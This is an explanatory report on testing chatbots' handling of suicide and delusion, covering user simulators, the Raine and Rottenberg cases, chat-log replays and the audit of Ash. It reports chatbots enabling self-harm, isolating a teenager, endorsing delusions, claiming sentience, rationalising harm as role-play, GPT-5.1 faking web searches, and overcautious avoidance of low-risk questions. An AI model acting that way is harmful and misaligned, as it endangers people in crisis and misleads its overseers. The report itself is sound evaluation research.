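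| Who played the user | Words per conversation | Distance from real users: feedback | Distance from real users: personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
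| Gemma 3, detailed persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The general models were easier to deal with than real people. The models wrote far more, praised the chatbot more and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

Detailed personas made the oversharing worse with all three models, which is a problem for crisis tests because they depend on such personas. A likely reason is that a model given a page of background tends to bring it up, whereas real people know far more about their own lives but mention little of it.

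UserLM came closest to real users overall, but some of the real chats came from a collection it had been trained on, which probably helped. However, it was the worst at matching how emotion varies from one subject to another. The researchers used only the "non-toxic" part of that collection, so the comparison may have left out conversations about self-harm.

In crisis tests, the bias towards easy users can be countered by a bias towards difficult ones. In SIM-VAIL and some of the other tests described earlier, the simulated user was trying to make the chatbot fail. Such a user can be more persistent than most real people, but also more articulate and forthcoming. The two biases might roughly cancel out in the overall failure rate, but the test would still find too many failures where the chatbot gives in to pressure and too few where the user never makes clear that anything is wrong.

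### Simulators that pass for human

Newer simulators are much harder to tell from real people. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one on real customer-service chats. It first learned to imitate customers' messages, then practised whole conversations, with rewards for following the same course as the real customer and ending the same way. In 500 comparisons, people who saw a real chat next to a simulated one picked out the real customer 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. People picked correctly more than 98% of the time when general models played the customer.

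The judges' reasons match the faults other researchers have found. The judges said Gemini's simulated customers lacked human imperfections in 97% of cases, gave too much information at once in 87% and were too cooperative in 81%. For TRACER, the figures were 3%, 0.8% and 27%.

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who give work to AI agents. The simulator receives its persona's background, but its instructions are to write briefly, reveal its needs gradually and correct the agent's mistakes. In a blind test, judges thought that 72% of the simulated transcripts and 75% of the real ones came from real people.

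These results are evidence that simulated users don't always sound like chatbots, but the PersonaForge result is weaker than it looks. The test used only 16 transcripts of each kind, and the judges also labelled 62% to 66% of transcripts from two cruder versions as human, so they may have tended to say "human" regardless. Lv and colleagues also matched the number of turns across the groups, so the test couldn't show whether the simulated users stopped when real ones would.

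The TRACER experiments give direct evidence that a simulated user can sound human without behaving like real users. Judges comparing real customers with a version of TRACER that had only the first stage of training picked out the real customer just 62% of the time, so the simulation was fairly convincing. But Chen and colleagues found that it gave its contact details in only 12% of chats, while real customers gave theirs in 51% of the test chats. Someone reading a single transcript couldn't notice this difference, because many real customers don't give their details either.

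The full version got the overall rate almost exactly right, at 50.5%. But when the researchers sorted the chats into 762 groups of similar customers, the simulated and real rates within a group differed by 16.5 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is chance, because the groups contained only about five chats each. Still, an accurate overall rate can hide errors about particular kinds of people, and in a crisis test those could be the people at greatest risk.

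Simulated users seem more reliable for comparing chatbots than for estimating how often one fails. Seven chatbots ranked in nearly the same order whether TRACER or human role-players acted as the customer, but their success rates were about 7 to 20 points higher with TRACER. The role-players covered only a sample of the situations. Lv and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the model playing the user. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.2% when another copy of itself played the user and 79.7% when GPT-5.5 did, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. Neither study involved anyone in distress, so it is unclear whether rankings are as stable in crisis conversations.

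### The person missing from the sample

In a blind test, judges decide whether a transcript could have come from a real person. But a chatbot's failure rate also depends on the mix of people in the test, such as how many disclose something explicitly and how many do so indirectly. That mix can be wrong even if every simulated user perfectly imitates someone. Judges who see the transcripts one at a time can't detect this, because a single transcript doesn't show how common that kind of person is.

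The problem is worst for rare users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 500 users would include fewer than one such person on average, and there is a 47% chance (0.9985⁵⁰⁰) that it would include none. A simulator that couldn't play a suicidal person at all could therefore do almost perfectly in a blind test as large as TRACER's. Training on real chats has the same problem. TRACER was trained on 8,040 chats, and a random sample of that many users would include about 12 such people. It would include more who only hint at suicidal plans or use coded language, but someone would first have to recognise them.

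To ensure that they include people in danger, crisis tests simulate many more people at risk than a random sample would contain. VERA-MH now has 100 personas, and clinicians set the mix at 30% high risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. A tester could reweight the results to match the real proportions, provided that the simulated people at each level of risk resemble real people at that level.

It is hard to make simulated users representative of real people, because real people's characteristics are correlated. Belli and colleagues assigned traits other than risk, such as social isolation and willingness to disclose, at random and independently of each other within each level of risk. Suppose that half of the people at high risk are isolated and half say little about their suicidal thoughts. If the two traits are independent, a quarter of the group will have both. If the isolated people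 are the same ones who say little, half of the group will have both. The test would then include only half as many of these people as it should, and they are the hardest to recognise and have the fewest people around them to notice that they are at risk. Clinicians can make an informed guess about how such traits combine, but checking that guess requires evidence from people who were actually in crisis.

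## Transcripts and case reports from people who were harmed

After a death or a breakdown, families and users sometimes share the conversations that came before it. These transcripts record what real people in danger said, including which subjects they avoided and which they returned to for months. Simulated users can only approximate this. But people usually come forward because something went badly wrong, so those who had similar conversations and came to no harm are unlikely to appear in a lawsuit, a newspaper or a researcher's dataset.

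A single transcript can prove that a failure is possible, and a long one can show how it developed. Even a large collection can't show how often chatbots fail or whether they caused the harm. Suppose 100,000 people in distress use a chatbot, 20 of them come to serious harm, and transcripts show that ten of those 20 received bad replies. To estimate how often the chatbot fails, or whether its bad replies are linked to harm, researchers would also need to know how many of the other 99,980 users received bad replies.

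| People who received bad replies | Harmed after bad replies | Harmed after acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 100,000 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 99,000 (0.01%) |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 10 of 50,000 (0.02%) | 10 of 50,000 (0.02%) |

In the first row, bad replies are rare, and harm is about 100 times as common among the people who received them. In the second, half of all users receive bad replies, and harm is no more common among them. Someone with only the 20 transcripts can't tell these situations apart. Even the pattern in the first row wouldn't prove that the replies caused harm, because people in the worst state may be the most likely both to prompt bad replies and to come to harm. To learn how common bad replies are, researchers need conversations chosen without regard to how they ended.

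### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Late that autumn he started telling it about his loneliness, and later about his thoughts of suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents give their account of the conversations in the *First Amended Complaint* that their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

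The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's despair when a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help. They say that it gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025, and that it recognised a medical emergency from photographs he uploaded but continued the conversation. It allegedly told him that it knew him better than his brother did, discouraged him from letting his family find evidence of his plans, and offered to draft a farewell note. If this account is accurate, ChatGPT steered him away from people who could have helped, which is worse than leaving out a crisis referral.

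According to the parents' complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, the parents say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care in risky situations. Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

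The timing is weak evidence that the February change caused the increase, since a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. Continuing the conversation isn't necessarily a mistake, since a refusal can also endanger someone, as Goel and colleagues argue. OpenAI says it was training its models throughout this period to steer people towards help. The more serious allegations concern what ChatGPT said when it continued the conversation, because the instruction not to enable self-harm should have ruled out much of it.

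The family also alleges that OpenAI compressed its safety tests to release GPT-4o early, and that it tested the model on isolated prompts when the danger lay in long conversations. Isolated prompts could well have missed the behaviour the family describes. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, did well on Anthropic's single-message tests but poorly in its longer scenarios. That doesn't show which tests OpenAI ran on GPT-4o, though the court case may eventually do so.

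### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said he had told the chatbot that he'd had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. LexisNexis, citing NBC's report on the filing, says the company also alleged misuse of the product.

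OpenAI also says in its answer that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company says that in his last days and weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be largely true. In the Transluce tests and the Canadian audit, chatbots offered both help and harmful content, so a chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and also say the things that the Raines describe.

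The number of referrals also means little without knowing how many messages called for one. By the family's count, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so 100 referrals over several months could be a small share of the replies that needed one, or a large share if he showed signs of danger in only 120 messages. The total would also hide the kind of drift that OpenAI admitted in August 2025 if most of the referrals came early and few came in the final weeks.

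Each side has also chosen which parts of the record to emphasise. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025, the company said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

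The full transcripts could show what ChatGPT wrote and when, but not what would have happened without it. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, but they don't settle that question either, because someone already at risk may also be especially vulnerable to a bad reply.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order paused the cases until the courts assigned that judge, and it did not address whether the allegations were true. On 27 February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the judge had not yet been assigned and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases.

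### When a person receives a referral but doesn't follow it

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Five months later, her parents discovered that she had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she had asked to act as a therapist called Harry. That August, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*.

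By Reiley's account, the chatbot gave her daughter a lot of sound advice. When Sophie said she was planning to end her life, it urged her to reach out to someone immediately. It put professional support at the top of a list of suggestions and recommended ordinary ways to cope with anxiety, such as exercise, journaling and breathing techniques. Sophie already had a human therapist, but she told the chatbot that she had not revealed her suicidal thoughts to anyone and did not intend to. About two months before she died, she did tell her parents.

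The reply urging her to reach out would have passed many of the tests in earlier sections. In it, the chatbot recognised the danger, encouraged her to seek human help and, as far as Reiley reports, said nothing harmful. But it couldn't make her act on the advice. A chatbot might do more by asking what was stopping her from telling her therapist, or by helping her work out how to begin that conversation. No one can know whether this would have changed what happened.

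Reiley argues that the chatbot made it easier for her daughter Sophie to hide how ill she was, because Sophie could talk about her suicidal thoughts without anyone stepping in. She doesn't say that the chatbot killed Sophie. She also reports that Sophie had asked it to improve the note she left for her family. Reiley asks whether a chatbot should have to alert someone in such a case, as a human therapist sometimes must. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature, introduced in 2026, partly addresses this, but it works only for people who nominate someone beforehand, which a person determined to hide their distress may not do.

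The two cases differ in what the chatbot allegedly did, but in both it reportedly gave referrals to someone who later died. A tester who counts only referrals would learn little from either. The tester would also need to know whether the person can and will use the help, and a transcript shows this only if the person comes back and says what happened.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Researchers at Stanford and other universities collected some of the logs through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.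 One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a language model look for them in every message. Because messages about suicide and violence were so sensitive, two researchers also read every user message that the model had labelled as expressing thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 labelled for violence. The table shows how often each kind of response appeared at least once in the next few messages.

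| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the person's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or enabled the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

When a person expressed suicidal thoughts, referring them to outside help counted as discouraging the harm. In over 40% of cases, the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor referred the person to help within those few messages, although it may have done so earlier or later. In roughly seven cases, it encouraged or enabled self-harm.

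The paper's introduction and main chart show the chatbot encouraging violent thoughts in a third of cases, but one passage in the text gives the figure as 17%. The lower figure may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. With either figure, the chatbot encouraged violence about as often as it discouraged it, or more often.

The percentages are imprecise even as descriptions of these 19 people. With 69 messages, chance could move the 56.4% figure by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger than that because several messages can come from the same person and the language model sometimes mislabels replies. In a check covering all 28 behaviours, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time.

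The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so finding such signs in all 19 logs can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. Most of the chatbots' messages were flattering or overly agreeable, but without logs from people who came to no harm, researchers can't tell whether these conversations were unusual in that way.

The logs are more useful for studying how conversations developed. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romantic replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely both to write romantic messages and to stay.

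Many participants had repeated crises while using the chatbot. Moore and colleagues infer that giving out helpline numbers may not be enough for everyone, and suggest exploring whether trained crisis responders could join the chat directly.

### Replaying the conversations with newer models

Most of these conversations were with models that developers have since replaced. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a paper by much of the same team, replayed parts of the logs to see how newer models would respond. It tested 16 models on 589 conversation histories, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 participants.

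As in Anthropic's prefilled tests, the researchers gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then continued from the original transcript, so the new reply never affected later messages. A language model checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of four of these behaviours.

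| Who wrote the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Enabled self-harm | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 3.0% | 30.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 0.0% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% | 20.6% |
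| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 3.6% |

The original chatbots' replies are a misleading baseline because, for each behaviour, the researchers chose passages in which the chatbot had clearly shown it. A second attempt would usually show less of the behaviour even if the model hadn't changed. GPT-4o, which wrote at least 64% of the original replies, endorsed delusions much less often when tested again. The missing system prompt and memory, or a different version of GPT-4o, may also explain part of the drop.

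It is fairer to compare newer models with the repeat test of GPT-4o than with the original transcripts. Across the four kinds of delusional behaviour in the test, the rate was 86.2% in the original transcripts, 50.3% when GPT-4o was retested and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. About half of the drop therefore appeared with GPT-4o itself. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the same test, nearly 35 percentage points, is still a large improvement. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o did in that test.

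Progress was uneven across companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions almost as often as the older GPT-4o, and Grok 4.20 endorsed them much more often. Only the GPT-5.4 models discouraged violence in more than 21% of replies. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better, and more reasoning made little difference. In its reasoning, a larger Qwen model often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

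Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions and never enabled self-harm, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. It would have ranked among the safest models on a test that measured only harmful behaviour.

The rates for self-harm and violence are based on few people. The passages for discouraging self-harm came from six participants, and those for enabling it from five. A model also doesn't need to discourage self-harm in every reply, since someone may have moved on to another subject, so GPT-5.4's 70% rate doesn't mean it failed 30% of the people at risk.

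### Adding more of the real conversation

The researchers also used the replays to test whether a model responds differently when given more of the conversation. They gave GPT-5.4 the same passages, preceded by up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Part of that increase could come from a change in the sample, because only long conversations could supply 350 earlier messages. The chatbot's earlier replies could also have influenced GPT-5.4. To separate their effect from that of the longer history, the researchers fitted this model to the results for each kind of behaviour:

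chance of the behaviour = a + b × (extra messages / 100) + c × (earlier share / 10%)

The earlier share is the percentage of previous chatbot replies that already showed the behaviour, and b is the change linked to 100 extra messages when that share stays the same. An extra 100 messages was linked to increases of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and 6 points in romantic or friendly attachment, and to a drop of about 4 points in discouragement of harm. It had no clear link to sycophancy or to helping someone cause harm.

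This is better evidence about long conversations than the tests with simulated users, because the user's latest message doesn't become harder as the history grows. But it still doesn't isolate the effect of length. The added messages came from conversations in which people were becoming delusional or suicidal, and the same number of messages about cooking might have had no effect. The formula also accounts for only one behaviour at a time in the chatbot's earlier replies.

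Moore and colleagues warn that the replays may underestimate problems in real products, since they leave out features such as memory between conversations. The replays could also exaggerate problems, because GPT-5.4 continued conversations that older chatbots had already steered badly. If it had replied from the start, some of those conversations might never have reached that point.

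## Audits of ordinary conversations

A random sample of a chatbot's conversations can show how often it fails, because nobody selected the conversations by outcome. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Slingshot AI's audit of a sample of 20,000 conversations with its mental health chatbot, Ash. The paper also describes tests of Ash and six general-purpose models on four existing benchmarks.

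### Benchmarks that disagree

The same models did much better on some benchmarks than on others. SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly unsafe requests, and another benchmark tests whether a model keeps refusing under repeated pressure over several turns. Nearly every model passed both almost every time. But on ten self-harm prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, the three GPT-5 models gave harmful replies 12% to 44% of the time. The table shows the share of acceptable replies.

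| Benchmark | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 99.95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated attempts to get information about suicide | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| The Center's self-harm prompts | 99.6% | 88% | 56% | 71% |

The grading may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o graded all three tests, but under different instructions. For SimpleSafetyTests, it judged whether a reply was safe and was reminded that a model can respond safely by offering help, refusing or explaining the risks. For the Center's prompts, it had to label as harmful any reply containing information that could enable self-harm. A reply that explained the risks but included a dangerous detail could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

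Ten prompts is also a very small set. The researchers sent each one 100 times, which shows how consistently a model answers those ten but not how it would answer others. A single prompt that always drew a harmful reply would add 10 percentage points to a model's failure rate. Ash's rate rose from 0.4% to 10% when the researchers followed each prompt with a message meant to get around its safety training. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with the same follow-up, at 10.5%.

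The remaining benchmark measures how directly a model answers 30 questions about suicide, which range from national statistics to dangerous requests. Ash answered directly 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for the GPT-5 models. Some of this caution is valuable. Ash never directly answered the five questions that clinicians had rated high risk, while GPT-5.1 answered them directly 79% of the time.

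But when asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find the best online resources, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, while the other six models did so 74% to 100% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash may have scored low on low-risk questions because it avoids questions indiscriminately. When someone having suicidal thoughts asked for advice, though, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more often than any other model.

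### How the audit worked

For the benchmarks, the researchers tested each model alone, without a system prompt or a finished product's safeguards. The audit covered Ash as people use it, where a crisis referral can come from the chatbot's reply or from a banner that a separate classifier displays. The researchers wanted to know how often both failed in the same conversation.

The researchers randomly selected 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from people who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model then graded each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists read each conversation that the model flagged but the classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement. The psychologists decided whether the person was at risk and, if so, whether Ash had given them crisis resources.

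| Stage of the audit | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged the conversation | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had already detected it | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed it | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Psychologists confirmed the risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Person received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

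Flagged conversations fell from 576 in September to 224 in December, mostly because the researchers adopted a stricter rule. In September, they followed up any conversation that the grader flagged at least once in four attempts. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags out of four. September's total would have been 258 under the stricter rule, so the drop doesn't mean that far fewer people were at risk in December.

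The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, so the two protections clearly had different blind spots. All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent:

- One user mentioned self-harm ambiguously at the very end of a conversation.
- Another agreed to reach out to someone, but Ash didn't give them a helpline.
- Ash helped a third user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning any resources. It had given this person crisis resources a week earlier, and did so again three days later. The user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

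Stamatis and colleagues count all three as failures. A grader that accepted any route to human help would have passed the conversation in which the user agreed to contact someone.

The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the grader flagged. This is not the chance that Ash fails a person at risk, because the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. They didn't review the 456 that the classifier had detected, some of which were probably false alarms too.

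### No failures in 600 conversations

An audit that starts with a grader misses any case the grader misses. To check for such cases, the researchers had clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's or classifier's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

A sample with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper limit to be the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

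(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 600 conversations, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. If Ash failed in one of every 200 conversations, the researchers would still have had about a 5% chance of finding no failures in their sample.

The 0.5% limit is a share of all conversations, but only 1% of the sample involved any risk. If the same is true of Ash's conversations in general, Ash could fail in half of the conversations that involved risk without exceeding that limit.

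The six relevant conversations alone give a better limit. The rule of three is too rough for a sample of six, but the full formula, (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, gives a limit of 39%. To lower that to 1%, the researchers would need about 300 conversations that involved risk, with no failures. At the rate they found, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations to get that many.

The random sample also helps put the three known failures in proportion. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations involved risk, there were about 200 risky conversations.

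| Group of conversations | Number | Three failures as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Grader flagged them | 800 | 0.38% |
| Involved risk (rough estimate) | 200 | 1.5% |
| Involved risk that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The 1.5% figure comes closest to the chance that Ash fails a person at risk, but the estimate of 200 is based on only six conversations. By that estimate, the classifier missed at least 80 of the 200, or 40%. A product that relied on the classifier alone would have left many more people without a referral.

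These percentages leave out failures that the grader missed. In the random sample, the grader flagged all six conversations that involved risk, along with five that didn't. But with only six cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues use the range from 54% to 100% to estimate that there were between three and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This estimate assumes that Ash handles the cases the grader misses as well as the ones it catches. Ash may well handle the missed cases worse, since hints too subtle for the grader may also be too subtle for the chatbot.

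The grader's instructions could also lead it to miss some people at risk of suicide. It is told to treat a user's explicit promise not to act on suicidal thoughts as a strong protective factor, and in most cases not to flag a user who makes that promise and is also engaged and seeking help. This is meant to spare people who are only distressed from an unnecessary crisis intervention. But in *Chatbot Safety*, Insel, a psychiatrist who led the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, says that most people who die by suicide deny that they intend to when asked.

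### A user with a private code

Real conversations contain things that test writers would be unlikely to invent. One Ash user had described a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the person was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't flag the messages because they didn't name self-harm or suicide, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

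A single-turn test couldn't have included this case, since the later messages make sense only to a reader who knows the code. It also illustrates how a longer history can help a chatbot. But it is one case that the researchers chose to describe, so it doesn't show how often Ash understands such codes.

### Why the result doesn't transfer to other chatbots

Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from the company. The researchers included several checks that could have made the company's product look bad, such as the blinded review. But the transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't check the psychologists' decisions.

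Ash is also very different from ChatGPT or Claude. Slingshot trained its model on psychotherapy data and expert annotations, and people open the app to talk about how they feel. Someone using a general chatbot might mention despair halfway through a request for help with an essay. The audit can't show how well ChatGPT would respond to that person, and the benchmarks can't either, because they leave out the products' safeguards. Even among Ash's users, those who agreed to share their conversations may be more trusting or less distressed than those who didn't.

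The audit counted a conversation as a success if the person received crisis resources, whether or not they used them. Insel knows of only one study of how many people follow up on such referrals. About a third said they would, but nobody verified how many contacted a crisis service.

No public audit of this kind exists for conversations with the large general chatbots. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no complete public source for how many conversations US users have with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or for how many of those go wrong. News coverage was a poor substitute, since the matching incident reports for 2025 included three about safety tests and three about broader warnings or statistics, alongside six about individual people.

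Developers could do such an audit themselves, and OpenAI already replays production traffic through new models before release. But people at risk make up a much smaller share of users on a general chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a random sample would need about 200,000 users to include 300 such people. Clinicians can't read the conversations of that many users, so a developer would have to search for the relevant ones automatically, and could again overlook the people whose distress is hardest to detect.

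### From percentages to people

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate:

800,000,000 × 0.15% = 1,200,000 people a week

If ChatGPT failed 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people who talk to it about suicide each week, that would be 12,000 people. OpenAI has not published the real failure rate. ChatGPT failed 9% of the time on OpenAI's deliberately hard test, which counts more than missing helplines. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gave the impression that this was the real rate, reporting that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time, which would be 108,000 people a week.

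The number of people at risk has probably grown along with ChatGPT, which had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). If the share at risk stayed the same, the number had risen from 1.2 million to 1.35 million by then. Multiplying these weekly figures by 52 would not give an annual total, because many of the same people probably return from week to week.

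The 0.15% figure may be too high or too low. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as it refined its methods and as people used ChatGPT differently. The figure also leaves out anyone who only hints at suicide. A separate estimate is that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would add at most another 560,000 people, since some would be in both groups.

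### Newer figures on how many people are at risk

More recent studies don't replace OpenAI's estimate, because they measure different things. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that published figures vary widely, from OpenAI's finding that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania to a report from the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions. Both could be right, since few teenagers who use chatbots as companions are having a psychiatric emergency. The 1% of Ash conversations that involved risk also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of people.

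*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey that also covers young adults, found that 19.2% of respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. That would be about 8.2 million young people in the United States. Most of those who had asked were not necessarily in crisis, and 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. But 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot in this way, so the people around them would have had little chance of finding out about a bad reply.

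The most vulnerable people may also be more likely to have a bad experience. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. Those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits to the other participants, but more reliance on the chatbot, more destabilising experiences and more replies that facilitated harm. These results are self-reported, and participants with suicidal thoughts may have had more conversations in which a harmful reply was possible. Participants had most often turned to AI because they feared burdening the people they loved, being judged, or facing consequences they couldn't control. To follow a crisis referral, they would have to tell another person, which they were trying to avoid.

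## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

Slingshot's audit of Ash counted failures that had already reached people. In June 2026 OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for estimating such failures before a model is released. To use it, Williams and colleagues replay real conversations through the unreleased model and count its bad replies. After the release, they check how well that count predicted the model's behaviour.

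### How a replay becomes a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A grader with fixed instructions counts the replies that show each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
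5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

If 11 of 200,000 replayed replies gave unsafe help with self-harm, for example, the forecast would be 5.5 per 100,000 replies.

The audit in the third step is meant to catch faults that no existing test measures, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.1, which used its browsing tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched the web, a fault they call calculator hacking. The audit would have revealed this before release, but the fault was fairly common, so this result is only weak evidence that the audit would catch a rare one.

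The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. A GPT-5 grader checked one reply per conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including inventing facts and helping with violence.

The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then replaced them in April 2026 after improving the replay system. People were already using the model by then, but the researchers had not yet looked at how it was behaving.

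### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

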